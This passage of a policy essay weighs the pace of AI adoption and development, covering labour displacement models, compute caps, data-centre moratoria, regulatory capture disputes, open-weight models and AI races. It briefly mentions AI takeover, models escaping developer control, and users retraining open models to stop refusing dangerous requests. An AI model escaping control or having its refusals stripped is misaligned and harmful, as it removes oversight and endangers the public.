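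Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning instead ask how heavily a government should tax robots to redistribute income when it cannot fully compensate the people who lose from them. For the United States, they estimate a tax of between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. A tax that small might change a few close decisions, but it would hardly stop a company from buying a machine that halved its costs. Their estimate is for industrial robots, and AI that affects many occupations at once could justify a different rate.

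Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a reason for caution other than retraining. In their model, society learns only gradually what harm a new technology does, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster as evidence accumulates. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, it is best to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. This matters most for uses that are hard to reverse, such as handing a power grid to AI agents. A firm that regrets using a chatbot for customer complaints can hire people again, although the people it dismissed may have lost their homes by then.

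### What slower adoption costs

Slower adoption reduces output and delays services for everyone, including workers. Patients whose clinic puts off using AI wait longer for results, and some may die during the delay. In Levy Yeyati's model, fast adoption is better for society as a whole, despite the disruption, if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 per cent. The threshold is 12 per cent if one counts only market output and not the free time of people who have stopped working.

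These are one-off gains, not yearly growth rates, and many forecasters expect more from AI. Acemoglu, who expects a gain of about half a percentage point over ten years, has a reason to prefer the slow path. Someone who expects AI to double output should prefer the fast path and use part of the gain to help the people it displaces. People therefore disagree about speed partly because they disagree about how productive AI will be.

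More training places would achieve some of what a slower transition would. The threshold falls to 3.4 per cent with the highest training capacity Levy Yeyati considers. It rises to 9 per cent as capacity tightens, then falls slightly when places are very scarce, because many workers then drop out even on the slow path.

The thresholds do not depend on who receives the gain. Because the calculation gives no extra weight to displaced workers, an economy can pass the test even if they lose heavily and everyone else profits. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, would require a larger gain. But the model may exaggerate the losses, since it assigns no value to time spent in the queue and does not shorten a worker's remaining career while she waits.

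The founders of Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, reject slower automation altogether. Their company aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown. In their 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written", they argue that inventions tend to appear once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, regardless of who makes them. They accept that AI will at first assist workers, but think systems that replace workers will eventually take customers from those that only assist them. They also think the benefits of full automation will far outweigh its downsides, and conclude that people should speed it up.

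Even if the founders are right that nobody can prevent full automation, governments might still be able to influence when it happens. Levy Yeyati's two economies eventually automate the same work, but three times as many displaced workers leave the labour force in the faster one. A stronger reply from the founders would be that workers can change jobs easily enough for fast automation to do little harm.

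All three had previously helped write *GATE* (2025), a model of an increasingly automated economy that makes the same assumption. By default, people in the model move seamlessly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Users can switch to the opposite extreme, in which nobody can move, but the paper calls that assumption "extremely conservative". It leaves to later versions the cases in between, where retraining takes time and the speed of automation matters most to workers.

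### Slower research with faster diffusion

Some proposals would slow frontier AI development while speeding up the spread of existing AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), by Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the think tank Institute for Progress, sets out measures they consider worthwhile even if the risks of automated AI research turn out to be small. They want any intervention to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to delay the spread of AI as little as possible or, ideally, speed it up. It should also cost little, avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and not create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

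Their sixth recommendation is the closest to a plan for pacing AI progress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would set thresholds of unacceptable risk for AI systems that do AI research. If a system crossed one, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power from that research to safety, defences against attacks, and spreading the use of AI. In an earlier post on Noahpinion, Fist and Khan argue that this need not slow innovation overall, because the same researchers could build applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They do not think the evidence justifies such a shift yet.

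This kind of pacing could bring workers both the gains and the disruption sooner. If the extra resources doubled the growth of AI use in the office example, firms would use AI for 30 per cent of tasks instead of 20 per cent after two years. Someone who fears mass displacement more than catastrophe might reasonably prefer no pacing. None of the plan's 23 recommendations concerns people who lose their jobs, so it would need to be accompanied by more training capacity or income support such as wage insurance.

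*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives figures for a similar idea. AI companies would log how they use their chips and publish the totals, which independent auditors would check. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64 to 19 per cent. The share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for safety and other research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

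Gan models the same three-way division of computing power. At full speed, the company gives 45 per cent to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research, and needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. The value of its services to customers depends on the square root of the product of the computing power that serves them and the quality of the model.

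One of the rules Gan considers caps capability research at 7.7 per cent of computing power and reserves 25 per cent for safety, which leaves customers with about 67 per cent instead of 45. By the square-root rule, this makes services about 22 per cent more valuable straight away. But it also delays better models, so the improvement that would make services 3.2 times as valuable with the same computing power takes 30 months instead of 18. The cap therefore benefits people who are content with current models, while those who need much better ones have to wait.

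Another way to pace AI development is to withhold services at first. In the version of Gan's safety-first plan in which customers lose the least, the company spends seven and a half months only on safety research and provides no services. It can then resume development with a smaller share of its computing power, because the total has grown. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years but only 4.1 per cent over five, compared with 13 per cent in the version that allows for less productive safety research.

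A pause can also make the later change more abrupt. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. If the company stopped capability research for the first year and then resumed it with half of its computing power, the same share as before, the equations imply that it would make 18 months' worth of progress in about 11 months. Programmers would have a year's notice, but Levy Yeyati's model suggests they should fear the faster upheaval that followed. To prevent this, a rule would also have to limit the pace after the pause. Gan's model includes customers but no workers, so it cannot measure how either pattern would affect jobs.

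Slower research is not always safer, either. If the company learned nothing from safety research, the rule that caps capability research at 7.7 per cent would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer operating each dangerous model. In ten versions of the scenario where safety research works, the same type of rule lowers the chance by 15 to 71 percentage points.

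Some people support pacing because they want rapid growth. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, puts it as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about how haste causes mistakes that take longer to fix. This could happen, for example, if a backlash against AI led to badly designed measures such as broad bans on data centres, as Fist and colleagues warn it could.

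Slowing AI development could bring its gains sooner if it prevented a longer delay. Suppose that full speed carries a 30 per cent chance of an accident that leads governments to ban AI development for five years. The expected delay is 1.5 years. If a year of pacing cuts that chance to 5 per cent, the expected delay falls to 1.25 years, including the year of pacing. If the original chance was only 20 per cent, full speed has an expected delay of one year, which is shorter than the delay with pacing. Nobody knows the real chance, but someone who cares only about growth could support pacing if they thought a political backlash was likely enough.

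Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that AI companies' calls for pacing may be sincere, but points out that a slowdown would also help them strategically by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid progress has created. An overhang is a gap that opens when one thing advances faster than another that should keep up with it, such as the gap between what models can do in an office and what firms use them for.

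### A halt to building data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a much blunter measure in December 2025, a moratorium on building data centres. He said it would give democracy a chance to catch up and ensure that AI's benefits did not go only to the richest 1 per cent. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, answered him in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026). He accepts that people are worried about lost jobs and higher electricity bills, but he thinks that no regulation will stop AI and that slowing it would let China write the rules.

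He would give employers tax credits for training workers in partnership with universities, unions and schools. He would also offer AI companies faster permits and grid connections on terms that protect local electricity customers.

A moratorium would do little for most office workers at first, because existing data centres would keep running and firms could keep adopting current models. As computing power became scarce, AI companies would have to choose between using it for research and serving customers. A company in a close race might protect its research. Progress on the most advanced models would then slow only slightly, while ordinary users paid more or lost access. That would slow automation, which may please labour advocates, but Larsen and Dean want nearly the opposite.

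But a moratorium is much easier to enforce than their plan, because inspectors can see whether anyone is building a data centre, while auditors may struggle to tell safety research from capability research inside a company.

Liccardo's training credits directly address the bottleneck in Levy Yeyati's model, but he gives no figures for how many places they would create or how soon, so it is unclear whether they would be enough. He also relies on studies that suggest AI will generate millions of new jobs, but the people who lose their old jobs may not be able to do the new ones. Construction work is a weak argument against a moratorium, because he says electricians are so scarce that the shortage raises the cost of housing. Many of those who now wire data centres could presumably build homes instead.

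His case is stronger on electricity bills. Data centres used 4 to 5 per cent of US electricity in 2024 and could use 9 to 17 per cent by 2030, according to a projection that Fist and colleagues cite. They propose special zones for communities that volunteer to host data centres. Developers would have to provide or buy enough new generating capacity, pay for necessary grid upgrades and sign enforceable agreements on benefits such as direct payments, school funding or apprenticeships. If regulators enforced them, those terms would protect residents from higher bills while keeping the investment. A moratorium would protect residents from new demand more reliably, but they would get no payments.

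The argument about China depends on how long a halt lasts. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have access to about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, and that their models are about eight months ahead. A short halt would preserve most of that advantage, but a long one could erase it if China kept building.

Some states have acted without waiting for Congress. By the time Fist and colleagues wrote, New York had paused permits for the largest new data centres, Texas had halted new grid approvals until it completed an audit, and fourteen states were considering moratoria. Sanders would withhold permission to build until the public has protections, while Liccardo would speed up permission for companies that agree to provide those protections.

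## Do safety rules concentrate wealth and power, or does the race do so?

Deployment proponents warn that requiring expensive safety tests before an AI model can be sold will leave the market to a few rich companies, which can then charge everyone else more. They often accuse those companies of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Many safety advocates reply that a race without rules concentrates wealth and power even more, because whoever builds the most capable AI first may keep nearly all the rewards.

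### The cost of complying

The capture argument is that safety rules favour large companies because compliance has fixed costs. A company has to hire lawyers, run tests and write reports whether its project is large or small. If this costs $20 million, it adds 2 per cent to the budget of a $1 billion project but 40 per cent to the budget of a $50 million project. Investors who would have paid for the small project at $50 million may refuse at $70 million. If enough small companies give up, the remaining suppliers face less competition and can raise their prices and profits.

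The large company also pays the $20 million, so it gains only if weaker competition earns it more than that. And a $50 million project may be too small to compete with frontier models, in which case losing it would not affect their price.

The argument is strongest when a large company already runs the required tests, because the law then adds costs only for its rivals. Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2025 when it endorsed Senate Bill 53, a California law on AI transparency. The company wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies were already doing.

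Lawmakers can exempt small companies. The table shows the $20 million as a share of each project's budget, with and without an exemption for projects of up to $500 million.

| Project budget | Rule for everyone | Rule only above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |
| $400 million | 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |

The exemption removes the burden where it is heaviest, but it also gives companies a reason to stay small. Expanding a project from $490 million to $510 million would cost $20 million, plus another $20 million for compliance. Phasing in the duties would make that increase more gradual. It is harder to deal with cheap projects that produce dangerous models, which become more likely as training methods improve. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover those projects, but their developers would again face the 40 per cent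 burden.

### Sacks's accusation

The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Vice President JD Vance had also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*).

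Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). According to The Decoder, he pointed out that Senate Bill 53 affects only companies making more than $500 million. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he had already told a radio station that he did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

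The opposition to the bill also counts against Sacks. Several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded changes, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it openly. If the big AI companies had expected the law to protect their profits, more of them would presumably have supported it. Legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company above the threshold. Fines this small can hardly crush start-ups, but they may not restrain large companies much either.

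The 2026 proposals would cost far more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. When Amodei published his legislative plan in November, Sacks called it regulatory capture too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Exemptions for small companies would matter much more under that plan than they did in California.

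Rich companies and investors can also profit from weak rules, and they spend money to get them. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by billionaires, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules.

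Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down on their own, but opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process for models. He would rely instead on market pressure and product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a product that harms them.

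Under a liability system, companies can enter the market without permission, but they cannot pay more in damages than they own. If a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but its owners can expect to lose only $100 million. The owners of a start-up worth $50 million that takes the same risk can expect to lose $500,000. Liability therefore gives small companies the least reason to avoid a catastrophe, which is an argument against exempting them from other rules.

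### Models for selected organisations

A developer can limit the danger from a finished model by giving it only to selected organisations at first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented and credits the announcement with a remarkable shift in the US debate over AI policy. A model that finds security holes helps whoever uses it first, so banks and software makers can repair the holes if they get it before criminals do.

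The selected organisations also gain an advantage over their competitors. Suppose a large bank gets such a model in April and a small credit union gets it in October. For six months the bank can check its systems cheaply, while the credit union has to pay human specialists or go without. The credit union benefits when a software maker fixes a program they both use, but it gets no help with its own systems.

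Axios reported in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that officials and companies were settling such questions through improvised channels. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos rollout because major US banks were going to use the model. A credit union could not easily take its concerns to him. Axios also quoted Adam Gleave of the safety research group FAR.AI, who warned that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", so holding back one model works only until a competitor releases a similar one.

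The government has also decided who may use a model. In 2026 it ordered the suspension of all access to two later Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" about how the White House vets models. Altman, whose company had just received permission for a wide release, called the process very productive. Sacks warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy for beating China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

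Some deployment proponents fear that restricted release will become permanent. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Baker took this to mean that Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who can use very powerful AI, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He attributed the remark only to people he trusts, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei wants. But such an arrangement could arise without anyone intending it if each new model seemed too dangerous for general release. Published criteria for access, places for small organisations and a deadline for officials to justify extending the restrictions would make that less likely.

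### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer choose who uses them, so any rule that requires developers to control access threatens open-weight models more than closed ones. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, wrote about this in a 2026 essay on open-source AI. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites him and the writer Cory Doctorow among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

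Small users benefit from open-weight models mostly through lower prices. A law firm might pay $10 to have a closed model read a batch of contracts when the computing costs $2. If someone publishes the weights of an equally good model, any company with suitable chips can offer the same service, and competition pushes the price towards $2. The law firm gains even if it never switches, because the owner of the closed model has to cut its price to keep customers. Users can also adapt an open-weight model to a rare language, run it on their own computers so that private records stay there, and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt.

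Safety advocates object that nobody can undo the release of a downloadable model. If a developer finds that its closed model helps people make biological weapons, it can block those requests or shut the model down. The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could work only because Anthropic and its partners controlled the computers that ran them. No government could enforce such an order on thousands of private machines. People who download a model can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

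Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. If AI gives a decisive advantage to whoever controls it, spreading it prevents one company or government from dominating the rest. But the same model could also let a few people kill millions, in which case spreading it increases the number of people who could do so.

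A ban on publishing any weights would protect the profits of closed-model companies without adding much safety, since most models are not that dangerous. A limit that applied only to models with specific dangerous abilities would leave small users with many cheap alternatives. Developers could also delay publishing a model's weights until companies had repaired the security holes it can find. If the repairs took a year, the law firm would pay an extra $8 per batch during that time. Delay would protect less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better ventilation take much longer to spread than software repairs.

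### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

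AI companies could pay the outside evaluators checking their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require them to have licences. Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, said evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

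Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. It would override several state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from failing to block it. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

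The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's public position. In June 2026 the company had asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Amodei had written that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

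Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company circulating a bill is showing Congress what terms it would accept, so the weak terms matter even if the company would prefer stronger ones.

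Anthropic's bill provides for cheap audits by self-certified evaluators, whereas Sacks's account of the company's strategy would lead us to expect rules too expensive for small rivals. Such audits fit a different kind of capture, in which a company obtains weak rules for itself and a law that prevents states from imposing stronger ones. A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic, which had just had two models suspended, wanted protection from arbitrary officials. Court review would provide some protection, but the company could have kept that review in the bill and still let judges consider the danger of leaving a model in use.

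### Who checks the leading companies?

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but says that all his proposals for pacing benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He is particularly doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, he says, the money will come from people who have invested heavily in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

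Amodei draws a comparison with banks, where government supervisors work alongside employees. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the law requires it and regulators can impose severe fines. Amodei's later plan for legislation partly answers this objection because it would make audits compulsory and let government agencies carry them out. The salary problem would remain, but a levy on AI companies could pay the evaluators if a public agency, rather than the company under inspection, hired them and set their wages.

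Critics with very different aims share Karpf's distrust. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei proposed as an evaluator. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, told Axios that regulation "should never come from industry". Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Sacks also wants liability, but in place of an approval process.

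### How a race concentrates power

Large AI developers could dominate the economy even without safety rules, because economies of scale favour them. AI that helps build its successor could also turn a small lead into a large one. The winner might gain political power as well as money. Executives and rulers now depend on employees, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do those jobs, a few people could run a company or a government with much less need for anyone else's consent.

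The hope of such a prize can make companies neglect safety. Fudenberg and Koh study this with a game between two companies. Each can develop AI at any speed from zero to one, and safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, somewhere in between. While the more capable company is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Two numbers describe what they have to gain or lose:

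- α is the rate at which a company's profit grows as its own AI improves;
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's AI improves.

Whether the companies race depends on the effective risk, a single figure that sums up the danger of racing:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep up a joint slowdown;
- between that level and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects of the other;
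- above (1 − g)α, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival keeps racing.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, safety research moves at half of full speed and the effective risk is 0.9. The two limits are then 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible. By their formulas, two equally advanced companies that keep pace with safety research each expect profits worth 0.40 times their current yearly rate, compared with 0.34 if they race. But if a company with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing, the leader's expected profits fall from 0.3448 to 0.3396. The leader therefore races, even though both companies would be better off if neither did.

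In the version where the companies slow down, the leader waits while the other company catches up. Pacing can therefore reduce a lead, despite the fear that it always protects whoever is ahead. But a legal limit that held every company to the same speed would preserve the lead.

Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder. If a company can hide its progress for six months, it can race in secret while its rival slows down to let safety research keep up. In this example, when the rival finds out, the company is ahead by three months of full-speed development. Evaluators who report on internal models shorten the time a company can hide its progress, so their independence, which Karpf asks about, affects whether a joint slowdown can work.

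Having more companies in the race may also make restraint harder. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that when many actors share the harm from a choice, each has less reason to avoid it. If skipping a test saved a company $10 billion but caused $30 billion of expected losses across the industry, one of two equal companies would bear $15 billion and run the test, while one of ten would bear $3 billion and skip it. Customers want many competitors because competition lowers prices, but a safety agreement may be easier to maintain among a few companies.

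### Would sharing the rewards slow the race?

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas suggest that the effect of sharing profits depends on who receives the money, although Fudenberg and Koh do not model profit-sharing schemes themselves. The calculations below apply their limits to several invented arrangements.

| Arrangement | α | β | No joint slowdown below | Racing unstable above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
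| Original example | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| More of the profit goes to the leader | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Each company gives its rival a sixth of its profit | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A flat tax gives citizens half of all profits | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A steep tax takes a larger share of larger profits | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

In the original example, the effective risk is 0.9 and the companies may race. If more of the profit goes to the leader, racing remains stable until the risk exceeds 1.25. If each company instead owns a sixth of the other's profits, it gains less by pulling ahead and loses less by falling behind, and racing stops being stable at a risk of 0.75. This calculation holds only while the companies are close together, because a company far ahead earns most of the combined profit and again has nearly the original incentive to advance.

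In the model, a flat tax on profits halves what a company earns both from racing and from slowing down, so the company makes the same choice. The tax would make citizens richer but no safer. A tax that takes a larger share of larger profits weakens the incentive to race, because it reduces the reward for winning more than the reward for coming second. Under the steep tax in the table, a 1 per cent rise in a company's profit raises its after-tax income by only about 0.75 per cent. This tax would also give citizens an income, unlike an exchange of profits between two AI companies.

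None of these arrangements would do much to slow a company that is racing because it wants power or because it does not trust its rival with powerful AI. Before slowing down, such a company would need to know that its rival was slowing down too, and that neither company could later use its models to take control.

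## Do poorer countries gain more from speed or from caution?

Most people live in countries that will neither build frontier AI nor decide how fast others build it. Poorer countries could gain a great deal from cheap AI because they have few doctors, teachers and engineers. But they could also lose export work to it, and an AI catastrophe would reach them wherever it started. Slower frontier development would hurt them most if they need much better models than today's, and least if they mainly lack electricity, internet access and money.

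### Who uses AI and who has the chips

Microsoft estimates that 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South, which covers most of Africa, Asia and Latin America (reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

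| | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft warns of a widening divide in AI use between richer and poorer countries. The gap has grown in percentage points but has hardly changed in proportion, because use is growing at a similar rate in both groups.

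Countries within each group differ widely. In early 2026 the rate of AI use was 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, 31.3 per cent in the United States and, according to IT-Online, 23.1 per cent in South Africa. Some of the least developed countries were below 10 per cent in Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report*. Microsoft bases the rates on its own usage data, adjusted for internet access and the devices people own, so they are probably least accurate where most people go online only by phone. The rates also don't distinguish people who tried a chatbot once from people who use one all day.

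About 90 per cent of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66 per cent in the South. Among those online, roughly 31 per cent use AI in the North and 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access, and the newly connected used AI as much as those already online, 21 per cent of all people in the South would have been using AI in early 2026, instead of 15 per cent. That would have closed nearly half of the gap in AI use between North and South without any improvement in the models.

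According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. All other countries, including those in Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, share the remaining 18 per cent. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025.

A country without its own chips can still use AI, but it has to pay foreign companies and depend on foreign governments to allow access. When the US government suspended access to two Claude models in 2026, users in other countries had no say in the decision.

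### Doctors, teachers and engineers

Sub-Saharan Africa has a few doctors for every 10,000 people, while many European countries have more than 30. Whether AI helps Sub-Saharan Africa more than Europe depends on whether it assists doctors or can work without them.

A rich town might have 30 doctors per 10,000 people and a poor district three. If an AI assistant lets each doctor treat a fifth more patients, the town gains the equivalent of six doctors and the district gains less than one. If an AI can instead safely advise patients on its own, and does the work of three doctors in each place, capacity rises by a tenth in the town and doubles in the district. The same reasoning applies to a school without a maths teacher or a town council without an engineer.

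There is a good argument for developing better models quickly, as well as for spreading existing ones quickly. A model that makes occasional serious mistakes may be useful in a hospital where a doctor checks its advice, but dangerous in a village where nobody can. Poor countries may therefore need more reliable models than rich ones do. They would also need the models to work in their own languages. Malawi and Laos use AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict. Microsoft links this to their languages, which have little training text.

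Newer AI models work better in languages other than English, and this may have led more people to use them. On a standard test of knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from 50 per cent with a 2023 OpenAI model to 80 per cent with a 2024 one, while accuracy in English rose from 70 to 89 per cent. Microsoft thinks such improvements helped to raise AI use in Japan by 3.4 percentage points in one quarter, though it notes that new national policies also took effect. In South Korea, use rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. Both countries are rich and have good internet access, so the same improvement might raise use less in Malawi.

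The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most by adapting affordable "small AI", built for a single task, to local languages and needs. A small model that recognises crop diseases from a photograph, for example, does not depend on the next frontier model. If most of the gains come from tools like this, poor countries would lose little from slower frontier development. But developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so a pause might eventually hold back small models too.

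### From a discovery to a clinic

Even if AI finds a cure quickly, people in a poor country may wait many years for it. After trials and a regulator's approval, factories have to make enough of the medicine, someone has to pay for it, and drivers have to deliver it to clinics, often in cold storage. A health worker then has to be available to give it to the patient, and the patient has to be willing to take it. If a fifth of the remaining patients miss out at each of these last five steps, only about a third of those who need the medicine get it.

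In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei guessed that "maybe 50%" of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He pointed out that some discoveries make delivery easier, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, which needs far fewer clinic visits than treating each new infection. He also expected AI to plan eradication campaigns and deliveries better than people do. But he warned that corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments could get in the way, and that success would take a huge effort by governments, charities and AI companies.

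The history of HIV treatment suggests that Amodei's forecast is optimistic. In 1996, doctors began using effective drug combinations, which cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. Few Africans received them until generic manufacturers cut the price and foreign donors began to pay. By 2015, 19 years after the breakthrough, about half of people with HIV in eastern and southern Africa were taking the drugs. Amodei's period also starts when powerful AI appears, not when a particular cure does, so a cure found in the fourth year would have at most six years to reach people.

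The history of smallpox gives him more support. The vaccine dates from 1796, and people were still catching the disease in the 1970s. But governments began an intensive worldwide campaign in 1967, and the last natural case came only ten years later. With enough money and organisation, a simple treatment can reach almost everyone within a decade.

For patients in poor countries, delays in delivering treatments could matter more than a short pause in frontier AI development. A one-year pause would postpone a cure by a year everywhere. If half of the patients in a poor region then had to wait 19 years, as they did for HIV drugs, cutting that wait to ten years would get them the cure nine years sooner. Deployment proponents can rightly reply that the poor should have both faster discovery and faster delivery, but a policy that provides only faster discovery would leave most of the delay in place.

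Amodei was less confident about income than about health. He put average income at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario", which he said would not happen by default, was growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the natural spread of new technology. Ten years of that growth would raise average income in sub-Saharan Africa to about $12,400, a sixth of the current American level.

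### Lost exports and imported risk

Automation can take income out of a poor country. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in the Philippines $10 million a year and replaces it with AI that costs $2 million. The bank and its customers save $8 million, an American AI company earns $2 million, and the Philippines loses $10 million in exports. If all of them were in one country, its government could tax the winners to help the call-centre workers, but the Philippine government cannot tax an American bank's savings.

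Most workers in the poorest countries also have no unemployment insurance, whereas an American who loses her job can often claim benefits for some months.

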